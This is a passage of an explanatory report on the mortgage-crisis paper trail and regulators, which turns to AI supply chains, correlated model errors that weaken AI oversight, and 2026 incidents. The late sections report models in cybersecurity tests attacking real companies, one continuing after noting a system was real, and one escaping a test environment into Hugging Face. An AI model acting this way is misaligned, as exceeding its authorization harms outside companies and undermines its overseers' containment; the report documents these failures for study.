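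The Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, gathers data for the council. In 2024 it adopted a rule requiring certain firms to report daily on a part of the repo market that regulators had been unable to see clearly. The rule addresses the kind of gap in information that made the 2007 panic worse, but the office can only collect and study information and can't order a bank to stop lending.

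The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can write and enforce lending rules, and it supervises independent mortgage lenders as well as large banks. It is the most direct response to the failures described here because it took over the consumer-protection powers that the Federal Reserve had neglected, but by 2026 it was weaker than it had been in years.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office report quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. The bureau also closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It began only one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic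 Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory Priorities*. The bureau still lists mortgages among its priorities and says it is concentrating on cases with identifiable victims and measurable harm.

That approach has an obvious weakness in a housing boom, when rising prices can hide the harm until it is too late to prevent.

Courts have limited some of the cuts to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a plan to immediately dismiss about two-thirds of the bureau's workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog staff* (2026). The Trump administration had also argued that the bureau could not draw money from the Federal Reserve while the Fed was running at a loss. By September three district judges had rejected that argument, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's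 Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*.

Bank supervisors are also narrowing their work. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that the OCC and FDIC have adopted a rule that focuses enforcement on material financial risks, while several states are expanding their own consumer protection. Regulators now have much better records of swaps and short-term borrowing than they had in 2006, but the agency with the clearest power to stop bad mortgages has far fewer staff to use it.

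## How records of who owned the loans were lost

When borrowers stopped paying their home loans, many firms that tried to take their houses could not prove that they had the right to. Establishing who owned a loan was a much simpler matter than predicting house prices, the difficulty that regulators could cite for missing the danger. Ownership depended on a few signatures and on which firm had a particular document in its files.

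The record-keeping problem came to light after the credit losses and did not cause them, since a borrower whose papers were in order could default too. But it helps test the four views, because a mistake about house prices can't explain a missing document.

### Two papers and three sales

A mortgage loan usually involves two documents, as the law professor Katherine Porter (2010) told the congressional panel that oversaw the bank rescue. In the note, the borrower promises to repay the money. The mortgage, or in some states a deed of trust, gives the lender a claim on the house. US courts have long treated the mortgage as an accessory that goes with the debt.

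Suppose New Century made the $225,000 loan in the earlier example. In *The Paper Chase*, the law professor Adam Levitin (2013) describes how such a loan reached investors. It changed hands three times, going from New Century to the securitizer, then to a shell company called the depositor, and then to the trust. The depositor often had no employees and owned the loan only for an instant. Like the trust, it existed to protect the loan if an earlier owner went bankrupt. The contracts generally required each seller to sign the note over to the next owner, much as people sign over a check.

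| Sale | What should have happened | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New Century to the securitizer | New Century signs the note over, delivers it and assigns the mortgage | New Century keeps the note, or leaves the buyer's name blank on the assignment |
| Securitizer to the depositor | The securitizer does the same | Both companies belong to one bank, so nobody moves any paper |
| Depositor to the trust | The trustee receives the signed note, generally within 90 days for tax reasons | The loan is on the list attached to the contract, but the note stays where it was |

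None of these failures interrupted the payments, because the servicer passed on the household's money whether or not the note had arrived. A missing signature mattered only if the household stopped paying and someone asked the servicer to prove its right to foreclose. By then New Century was bankrupt and may have had nobody left to sign. A late transfer could also break the trust's rules or end its favorable tax treatment.

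In a New Jersey bankruptcy case, a Countrywide representative testified that securitization sponsors customarily kept the notes. Staff added the signatures only when they needed them for a foreclosure lawsuit. Levitin found many other court decisions consistent with this account, but says it isn't clear how common the practice was.

### A private registry

Buyers traditionally recorded each assignment of a mortgage at a county land office and paid a fee. In 1993 the main firms in the mortgage business founded Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS) so they could stop doing this. A lender would list MERS in the county records as the holder of the mortgage, acting "solely as nominee" for the lender and for anyone who bought the loan later. The loan could then be sold many times without anyone updating the county record. Members were supposed to record the transfers in MERS's own database.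 By one estimate, 60 percent of outstanding US mortgages were in MERS's name by 2007.

MERS had only about fifty employees. Its members' staff updated the database, and more than 20,000 of these staff had titles such as vice president of MERS, although MERS neither employed nor supervised them. MERS asked members to report changes of servicer but did not compel them to, and it let them decide whether to report changes of owner. For a securitized loan, the database typically named the trustee bank but not the trust, and a large bank could be trustee for thousands of trusts. Outsiders could look up a loan's current servicer but not its sales history.

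A federal judge called MERS "the Wikipedia of land registration systems". In a lawsuit against MERS, Delaware alleged errors in 21 percent of a sample of 100 loans. An audit of foreclosures in California found that MERS's records matched the beneficiary on the deed of trust only 42 percent of the time. Neither figure is a reliable error rate for the whole database, because Delaware was a plaintiff using a small sample and the audit covered loans already in trouble. Still, nobody could safely use the database as proof of ownership.

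Christopher Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also objected to the legal theory. He complained that MERS claimed both to own mortgages and to be only an agent for others who said they owned them, according to the ABA Journal's *Was Mortgage Registration System Built on ‘Foundation of Sand’?*

Levitin adds that an agent can act only for someone who has accepted the arrangement, and depositors rarely joined MERS. He thinks a mortgage may therefore have lost its priority over other loans on the same house when it passed through the depositor. If the house with a first loan of $180,000 and a second of $45,000 sells for $150,000 in foreclosure, the first lender normally gets all of the money. If the second loan moves ahead, the first lender gets only $105,000.

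vLex's *The Myths And Merits Of MERS* defends the system on the ground that the note and the mortgage do different jobs, so they need not be in the same name. MERS can hold the mortgage in the public records for the benefit of whoever owns the debt. The founders also had a respectable model in the Depository Trust Company, which holds most US stocks and bonds issued on paper and tracks the real owners on its own books. Levitin replies that investors' rights against the Depository Trust Company are set out in law and that the SEC supervises it. MERS had only contracts among its members and a law firm's opinion.

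Courts have disagreed about MERS's powers. Michigan's highest court allowed it to foreclose without a lawsuit, but Washington State's did not. The comparison with the Depository Trust Company is a fair defense of using one nominee for everyone, but not of using a database that nobody was required to keep accurate.

### Whether a contract was enough

The securitization industry also argued, more broadly, that the trusts owned the loans whatever had happened to the notes. This defense relied on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states adopt. Under Article 3, a seller transfers a note by signing and delivering it. A revision of Article 9, which took effect in most states in 2001, lets a seller transfer a note with little more than a written contract, and the mortgage transfers with it automatically.

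The industry's trade group, the American Securitization Forum, made this argument in a white paper. *The Big Fail* (2010), a post on the law blog Credit Slips, accepts that either method works for an ordinary sale between two parties but argues that the parties to a securitization could commit themselves to a stricter method. The agreements that created the trusts usually called for signed and delivered notes. Three lawyers, two of whom had worked on securitizations, answered that the sentence selling the loans was what transferred them. If the notes never arrived, they argued, the trust could sue for breach of contract but would still own the loans.

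Levitin thinks investors had good reasons to insist on the paper:

- A buyer who takes proper delivery of a note is largely protected from the borrower's complaints about the original lender.
- A later buyer who takes delivery in good faith can defeat an earlier buyer who has only a contract.
- A contract is only as good as the seller's own title, so the trust may have to prove every earlier sale as well.

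Suppose a dishonest lender sells the $225,000 loan by contract to one buyer on Monday and to another on Tuesday. Both contracts look complete, and neither buyer can see the other's. If both buyers had demanded the original note the borrower signed, the lender could have satisfied only one, unless the borrower had signed two.

The lawyers' argument explains who owned a loan better than it explains who could enforce it, and a foreclosure depends on the right to enforce. In January 2011, in *U.S. Bank v. Ibanez*, the highest court in Massachusetts held that two foreclosure sales were invalid because the banks, acting as trustees, had not shown that they held the mortgages when they sold the houses. U.S. Bank's written assignment was dated more than a year after its sale.

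The court later ruled that someone who bought a house at such an invalid sale did not own it. In a third case, it decided that a bank also needed a connection to the note, but it applied this rule only to future foreclosures to avoid casting doubt on past ones. Levitin points out that none of these rulings would have been controversial a generation earlier.

In a New York bankruptcy case, the servicer PHH filed a claim for a mortgage debt and then told the borrower's lawyer that U.S. Bank was the actual holder. PHH could produce the note, an affidavit and a power of attorney, but no assignment of the mortgage to U.S. Bank. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Bankruptcy Court Expunges Mortgage*, the court struck out the mortgage. Sather (2009) quotes a legal memorandum from what appears to be the same case, in which PHH's side conceded that nobody had signed an assignment when the loan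 was transferred.

Such outcomes were unusual. *In Defense of Free Houses* (2016) argues that when a bank sues to foreclose and loses, settled law should bar a second lawsuit and let the homeowner keep the house, and finds that state courts around the country have resisted this result. Levitin (2010) had told the Senate that the paperwork problems would mean fraud on the courts, doubtful titles and delay at best, and trillions of dollars in liabilities at worst, and what followed was much closer to his best case.

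### What the signers had checked

In states where a foreclosure requires a lawsuit, a servicer usually supports its case with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to have verified the facts of the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, said under questioning in a foreclosure case that he did not review the attached documents or much of the information in the affidavit. He also did not sign in front of a notary, although each affidavit had a notary's seal. He said he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, which leaves about a minute for each.

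People called this practice "robo-signing". GMAC stopped foreclosure sales in 23 states in September 2010, and JPMorgan, PNC and Bank of America soon announced their own pauses. The four companies serviced 37 percent of US home loans, according to figures Porter cites. Within weeks Bank of America was preparing to file 102,000 new affidavits.

While Stephan signed his own name to facts he had not checked, staff at DocX, a Georgia company that prepared documents for servicers, signed other people's names. The company's former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to fraud in federal court in November 2012. She admitted that employees had forged signatures on mortgage documents at her direction and notarized them as genuine. The scheme ran from 2003 to 2009 and involved more than a million documents. Many were assignments, so some papers that later seemed to prove who owned a mortgage were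 false.

In February 2012 the five largest servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the value was in help for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The servicers also promised that anyone who signed an affidavit would have personal knowledge of the facts. Borrowers who had lost their homes from 2008 through 2011 could receive a payment of about $1,480 without proving that the servicer had harmed them, so the number of payments does not show how many foreclosures were wrongful.

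### How often a foreclosure was wrong

The banks' main answer to the scandal over false affidavits was that the borrowers really had stopped paying. Bank of America's chief executive said that about a third of the homes it seized were vacant and that borrowers had typically not paid for 15 to 24 months. Porter thought the banks were probably correct but that this was beside the point, because even an obviously guilty person is entitled to a trial. She is right about the courts' rules, but to know how much harm the lost records did, we also need to know how many people lost a home they should have kept.

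In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the OTS reported on their examination of 14 servicers and about 2,800 foreclosure files. They found serious weaknesses in how servicers prepared documents and supervised outside firms. But the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had enough paperwork to show their right to foreclose. Only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was protected as a member of the armed forces or had filed for bankruptcy.

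This is the best evidence that borrowers who were up to date on their payments rarely lost their houses to foreclosure. But the examiners did not review each loan's full payment history, and they acknowledged that they could have missed misapplied payments and excessive fees, including some that had pushed a borrower into default.

A family that files for Chapter 13 bankruptcy can stop a foreclosure and catch up on missed payments over several years. To be paid, the mortgage company must file a claim with the note, the recorded mortgage and a breakdown of any interest and fees attached. In *Policing Lenders and Protecting Homeowners*, Porter (2008) reports on 1,768 such claims from 1,733 bankruptcies across the country. At least one of the three attachments was missing from 53 percent of the claims, and the note was missing from 40 percent.

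Porter also compared the amount each company claimed with the amount the borrower had listed. The company's figure was higher for 70 percent of the loans and lower for 25 percent. When the company claimed more, the average gap was $6,309. One claim included $31,273 in attorneys' fees, and another claim included $50 for a fax. Only 4 percent of the claims drew an objection.

The study shows that companies often ignored a simple rule about documents, even in court cases where the other side usually had a lawyer. The gaps don't show that companies overcharged 70 percent of these families, because people in financial trouble may lose track of interest and late fees. When a note wasn't attached, Porter says she can't tell from her data whether the company had mislaid it, had it but didn't bother to copy it, or had never received it.

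Some borrowers were certainly overcharged. In a Florida case from 2008, a lender conceded that its affidavit had included $2,114 in penalty interest that the borrower did not owe. It estimated that it might have wrongly charged the same amount in about 50 other cases. The court imposed sanctions of $95,000.

Regulators ordered a much larger review of individual foreclosures in 2011, but in January 2013 they ended it for most servicers in exchange for payments to borrowers, before the reviewers had finished. As a result, there is no reliable national error rate. The available evidence suggests that most people who lost their homes had fallen far behind on their loans, and that servicers charged the wrong amount more often than they pursued someone who owed nothing.

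### Why nobody had to notice

The bankruptcies Porter studied date from April 2006, when house prices had barely stopped rising, so the later surge in foreclosures doesn't fully explain the sloppy records. Those records had caused little trouble before because foreclosures were fairly rare and hardly anyone contested them. Levitin searched a legal database for court opinions on who had the right to foreclose and found 2,999 from 2007 to late 2013, compared with 297 in the previous seven years.

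Levitin offers two explanations that are hard to reconcile. One is that nobody saw the problem. Lawyers at elite firms designed the securitizations but never handled foreclosures. The lawyers who did were closer to debt collectors and had no say in the design. This is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, since each group followed its own routine and the fault appeared only when their work was combined.

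Levitin's other explanation is less innocent. He argues that the industry found the old formalities expensive, so it set up MERS and had Article 9 rewritten so quietly that hardly anyone but securitization lawyers knew. Sellers saved money when they put a deal together, while investors faced higher costs later when they had to enforce the loans, and investors could not see this because the wording of the agreements stayed the same. He also thinks the industry counted on being too big for courts to punish. But all fifty states adopted the revision openly, and Levitin has no direct evidence that its drafters foresaw the harm to investors.

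Investors could easily have checked for missing paperwork by having someone open a few hundred files and count the signed notes, which required no model of house prices. Levitin says that buyers of AAA securities generally believed they were taking no credit risk, so they must have seen the right to foreclose as somebody else's concern. The lost papers are therefore good evidence that knowledge was divided and that buyers lacked interest. They are weaker evidence of concealment, at least until servicers began to file false affidavits.

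The cost to investors was fairly small compared with the write-offs on CDOs, which Cordell and colleagues put at $420 billion. Porter cites an estimate that lawsuits by homeowners could cost up to $4 billion and the resulting delays another $6 billion.

### Old second mortgages

Some of these old second loans are causing trouble again because higher house prices have made them worth collecting. When the house with the $180,000 first loan and the $45,000 second loan was worth $150,000, a foreclosure would have brought the second lender nothing. Owners of such loans often stopped sending statements and sold the loans cheaply to debt collectors. If the house is now worth $350,000 and the household owes $120,000 on the first loan, a foreclosure sale could repay the second in full, with years of interest.

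Collectors have therefore begun to foreclose on second mortgages that borrowers had not heard about for a decade or more. Some borrowers thought the bank had forgiven the debt. To check whether the collector owns the loan and has calculated the interest correctly, borrowers need records from firms that may have closed long ago.

In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that a collector may break federal law by threatening to foreclose over a debt that is too old to enforce in court. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The law has not changed, but borrowers no longer have a clear official statement of how it applies to them.

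### The same car loans for several lenders

Tricolor, a Texas company that made car loans to people with poor credit, filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025. In a complaint announced in August 2026, the SEC (2026) alleged that the company had promised the same loans to several lenders and securitizations at once. Tricolor had raised more than $1.9 billion from investors in bonds backed by its loans since at least 2020, and still owed them more than $945 million when it failed. The SEC accused its executives of hiding an $800 million shortfall in collateral (Romero, 2026).

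Double pledging is like selling the same loan on Monday and again on Tuesday. If a company has $100 million of car loans and borrows $90 million from each of two lenders against those same loans, it owes $180 million. Each lender thinks it has more than enough collateral, but together they are $80 million short even if every driver pays. Either lender could discover this by comparing its list of loans with the other's. The SEC also alleges that executives altered data to make loans in default look current. Comparing the lists might not have revealed that.

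The SEC alleges deliberate fraud at Tricolor, whereas mortgage firms mostly seem to have lost track of ownership through haste and cost-cutting. Another difference, if the allegations are true, is that the uncertainty about ownership at Tricolor caused losses directly, because two lenders can't both collect the full value of one car loan.

Three former executives have pleaded guilty and are cooperating with prosecutors, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026). One of them is Tricolor's former chief operating officer (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). The founder and former chief executive, Daniel Chu, is fighting the charges. In August 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge, that he ran a criminal enterprise (Berg, 2026, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged'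 Lead Count*).

On November 20 the same court excluded some of Chu's text messages because investigators had kept long threads that went well beyond their warrants. The court found no bad faith and let prosecutors keep the rest of the evidence, according to Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026). Chu had not gone on trial by early December.

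## What the mortgage chain does and does not teach about AI supply chains

Tricolor's lenders could have found the double pledging by comparing their lists of car loans. A company that builds an AI product from other companies' parts may have no such list, because the finished product doesn't reveal what went into it. Researchers call the network of firms behind such a product an AI supply chain, and some of their worries about it closely resemble what went wrong with mortgages.

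### Who sees what in a layered AI product

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One company trains a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of examples. The app's developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized collection from two hospitals. Suppose that another firm turns the result into an agent that can also book appointments, that a clinic uses the agent, and that the developer of the original "base" model has hired an outside firm to test that model for dangers.

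| Party | Contributes | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Patient records | How staff collected the records | What a model learns from them |
| Base-model developer | The general model | Its training data and its own tests | The finished app and its patients |
| Fine-tuner | Specialized training | Its own data and results | The base model's training data |
| Agent builder | Access to calendars and other tools | What the agent is able to do | Why the model behaves as it does |
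| Deployer | Everyday use | Complaints and mistakes | Suppliers beyond the one it pays |
| Outside evaluator | Tests | The model's behavior in the tests | How later firms will change the model |

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). They call the limit of what a firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon".

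Hopkins and colleagues make the idea more exact by drawing the chain as a diagram, with an arrow from each part to whatever a firm builds from it. A firm that can see only two steps back will miss any connection between parts further away. For example, one of the hospitals might also have sold its records to the base model's developer. The app's developer could then test the app on patients whose records the base model was trained on, and the app would look better than it is. Similarly, an investor who bought two CDOs could own the same BBB tranche twice without noticing.

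An AI product can be harder to trace than a CDO. Each security in a CDO had a code that an analyst could use to find the loans, but fine-tuning blends the contributions of different firms. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a soup rather than Lego bricks, because different ingredients can produce models that behave the same way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looks for the connections in documents instead. It records a relationship only if it can identify both organizations, so it omits suppliers that the documents don't name.

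### What firms fail to pass on

A mortgage lender might doubt a borrower's income but pass on only the figures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes similar gaps in AI supply chains. A firm may withhold what it knows about a risk, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realize that it has created one.

Hopkins and colleagues measured how information degrades along a chain. In their example, an employer must explain to a rejected applicant why a hiring tool gave a low score. The tool relies on another firm's résumé model, which the employer can't examine, so it must combine the supplier's explanation with its own. Suppose the résumé score rises by 0.5 for each year of experience, and the hiring score rises by 0.4 for each point of résumé score. A year of experience then adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the hiring score. If both firms overstate their figure by 10 percent, the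 employer calculates 0.242, which is 21 percent too high. With four firms making the same overstatement, the error would be 46 percent.

Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so Hopkins and colleagues work with the average squared error. For a chain of *d* models, they prove that this error is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + *C*² + … + *C*^(*d*−2)).

Here *E* is the error in the first supplier's explanation, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how precisely each firm explains its own model. If *C* is 2 and *E* and *K* are both 1, the limit is 3 for a chain of two models and 15 for a chain of four. The limit grows this fast only if *C* is greater than 1.

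They then simulated such chains with small neural networks and artificial data. Longer chains and more suppliers per model both made the combined explanation differ more from the one that somebody with access to every model would have given. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to get a better result.

A second experiment tested how a base-model developer's choices affect the firms that build on its model. It used more than 10,000 image classifiers trained to tell water birds from land birds. Some base models had a fairness rule that discouraged them from treating pictures differently because of the background. A downstream developer then fine-tuned each model with a fairness rule of its own. The stronger the rule in the base model, the more accuracy the downstream developer had to give up for fairness, and the base developer's choice of rule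 mattered more than the downstream developer's. Fine-tuning could undo the original rule but made the model worse in other ways, so a developer who checked only whether the rule was still there would miss its effect.

These experiments show that the problem can arise, but give little evidence of how large it is in commercial products. The bird models were small, and fine-tuning changed only their last layer, which probably exaggerated the base model's influence.

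The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the capabilities and limits of their models for firms that build them into AI systems, with an exemption for many open-source models. This should help where a developer knows about a weakness and would otherwise keep quiet. But a developer can't document a fault it hasn't found, and its description of a base model may no longer be accurate after another firm fine-tunes the model.

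### Mistakes that models share

A clinic might try to protect itself by having several AI models check each summary. This helps more if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of faults. If they miss them independently, all three miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time, or once in 1,000. Now suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of error that none of the models can detect. That cause alone lets 5 percent of faults past all three checks. The remaining misses occasionally coincide, but they add only about 0.01 percent. So about 50 faults in 1,000 get through instead of one, and a fourth check with the same weakness would hardly help.

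The same arithmetic made a CDO's AAA tranches look safe, and several studies have now measured how far language models depart from independence. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

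Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related. A customer who paid for both to get a second opinion would almost never have seen them disagree on those questions.

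Developers often use language models as judges to grade the output of other models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5,

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 4.6. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even smaller figure, about 2.2 independent votes from nine judges, and finds that no way of weighting the votes recovers a third.

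At a correlation of 0.21, about 2.3 percent of faults would get past all three checks in the example. That is less than half the example's 5 percent, but 23 times what the clinic would expect if it assumed the checks failed independently.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87 percent of the models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 percent), though a user wouldn't necessarily know in advance which model was best. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. The vote may also have suffered because it counted weak models as much as strong ones.

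Some test questions mislead nearly everyone, and some have the wrong official answer. So when models often give the same wrong answers, they don't necessarily share a hidden defect, because people taking the same test might make the same mistakes. But whatever the cause, anyone who judges an answer by how many models give it will be overconfident.

Shared judgments can also do harm when people decide separately instead of voting. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If twenty employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole gap.

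### One contractor and four developers

A BBB tranche that was a reasonable purchase on its own could still be poor collateral for a CDO. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had a comparable problem with Irregular, a security contractor they shared. Irregular builds mock computer networks in which a model tries to break in and find hidden information. To find out what a model could do without its usual safeguards, developers may switch them off for these tests.

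Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions told its Claude models they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. This combination led the models to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The instructions would have been harmless in a sealed network, and an open connection can make a test more realistic if the model knows which systems are off limits.

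In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued even after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

The other developers described similar intrusions. OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. According to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, guessing a password for one and using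 login details it had found online for others. The table lists their accounts in order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew afterward |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Claude's first intrusions, and Gemini's | Apparently none of the firms |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three cases | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected companies | Also Irregular and two of the three companies |
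| Late July | Irregular tells the other developers; OpenAI hears on July 29 | All four developers |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account | The public, about Anthropic |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account | The public, about OpenAI |
| August 5 | Meta confirms its case | The public, about Meta |
| September 18 | Google confirms its cases, and Irregular confirms that all four developers had the same problem | The public, about all four |

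Until late July this was a clear case of divided knowledge. Anthropic says that because of a "misunderstanding" between it and Irregular, neither company knew about the open connection. The two affected companies that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a separate attack in which its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

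The intrusions were hard to find in the records because they occurred in only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, and that records of simulated attacks are full of suspicious activity anyway. But either firm could have discovered that a machine was online without reading the records, by trying to open a public web page from it. Like the missing mortgage notes, the connection could have been checked easily, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking beforehand would have revealed the problem sooner.

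From late July the problem was a lack of disclosure rather than ignorance. Irregular worked for all four developers, so it was the first firm in a position to see that they had the same problem. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that on August 7 the firm declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Google had known since the end of July but decided that it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

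Google did notify the authorities and make sure that the three companies knew, so its silence is less serious than that of the securitizers, who kept their due-diligence reports from the investors who stood to lose. The delay mainly affected people trying to judge how common such failures were and what caused them. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that what looked like four developers losing control of their models was largely one supplier's mistake.

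Even the number of incidents is in dispute. Irregular says the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. Anthropic says its three cases involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right. As with mortgages, a common cause makes the risks easier to fix but doesn't reduce the number of people who bear the losses. The developers' accounts add up to eight intrusions, though some may have hit the same website.

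Some cases that summer did not stem from a misunderstanding with one contractor. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that the institute still found 19 events in which models exceeded their authorization, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet, which may have contributed.

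### Who pays the evaluator

Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to EDRM. It therefore depends on business from the firms whose models it tests, as the rating agencies depended on business from the securitizers.

A securitizer wanted a high rating, but a developer that pays for a test of its model's dangerous abilities has some reason to want an accurate result, because it has to decide which safeguards the model needs. Developers could also come to want a favorable result if regulators or large customers made one a condition of sale.

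In the 2026 cases, the possible conflict of interest concerned disclosure rather than lenient grading. Irregular wrote that, out of respect for its customers' procedures, it had delayed its report until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. According to The Record, only three developers had disclosed incidents when the report came out, so Irregular either didn't count Google as a relevant customer or didn't wait for it. There is no evidence that Irregular kept quiet to protect its fees. It may have owed its customers confidentiality, and it said its investigation was still under way.

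The AI Security Institute has no such customers to protect, and The Record found its report more informative. The institute named the models, counted the incidents, said when it had detected them and promised an independent review. Irregular gave neither dates nor a total. The comparison gives some support to the idea that public evaluators can speak more freely, though a single comparison can't establish that payment explains the difference.

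The SEC's 2015 rules required publication of due-diligence findings for rated mortgage deals, so securitizers could no longer choose whether to disclose them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to publish each evaluator's findings. A duty to inform wouldn't have prevented the intrusions, since nobody knew the connection was open, but a duty to publish could have shortened the seven weeks that followed.

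### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these writers draw only part of the parallel. Kim and colleagues are concerned with shared errors, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* addresses the problem of knowledge that stays inside each firm. Hopkins and colleagues have similar concerns, but they see dividing the work among firms as a sign of a healthy industry, because it lowers costs and lets firms specialize. Mortgage securitization also let firms specialize, so specialization doesn't guarantee safety, but its benefits are a good reason not to assume that every long chain will fail as the subprime market did.

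Software leaves much better records than mortgage brokers did. Anthropic found all three of its cases within two days of starting to look, whereas nobody in 2007 could replay a broker's conversation with a borrower. Researchers can also give the same questions to hundreds of models and measure how often the models fail together. Researchers don't have to wait for a disaster to get this data, unlike Standard & Poor's, which had seen too few mortgage securities default.

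The records help only if someone reads them, and Claude's first intrusions went unnoticed for about three months. Measured correlations come from questions with known answers, so they may be a poor guide to kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test. The rating agencies had a similar problem when they relied on default data from years when house prices were rising.

Thousands of AI products may depend on a few base models, while subprime loans came from many lenders. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an upstream developer can break products by updating its model, and that the affected firms may be unable to reverse the change. But this concentration also makes faults easier to repair than they were in securitized mortgages, whose terms nobody could easily change. A developer can correct a fault for every customer who uses its model over the internet, though not for those who have already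 fine-tuned their own copy.

A shared AI fault would also spread losses differently. If many clinics use apps with the same weakness, many patients may get a wrong summary, but no contract concentrates the resulting losses on the owner of one thin slice, as tranches did with mortgage losses. Shared errors are most dangerous where someone relies on several checks and assumes they won't fail together.

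The ABX index gave the mortgage market a public warning in early 2007. AI buyers have no comparable price that reflects what informed people think about the chance that several AI products will fail together. An AI company's share price depends on its expected profits, which may have little to do with whether its models share a weakness with a rival's. Leaderboards rank models by accuracy, but the most accurate models share the most errors, so customers who pick the top models from three companies may get less independence than they expect. Short sellers such as Burry could earn a fortune by studying the loans, but there is no obvious way to profit as much from discovering that two AI models make the same mistakes.
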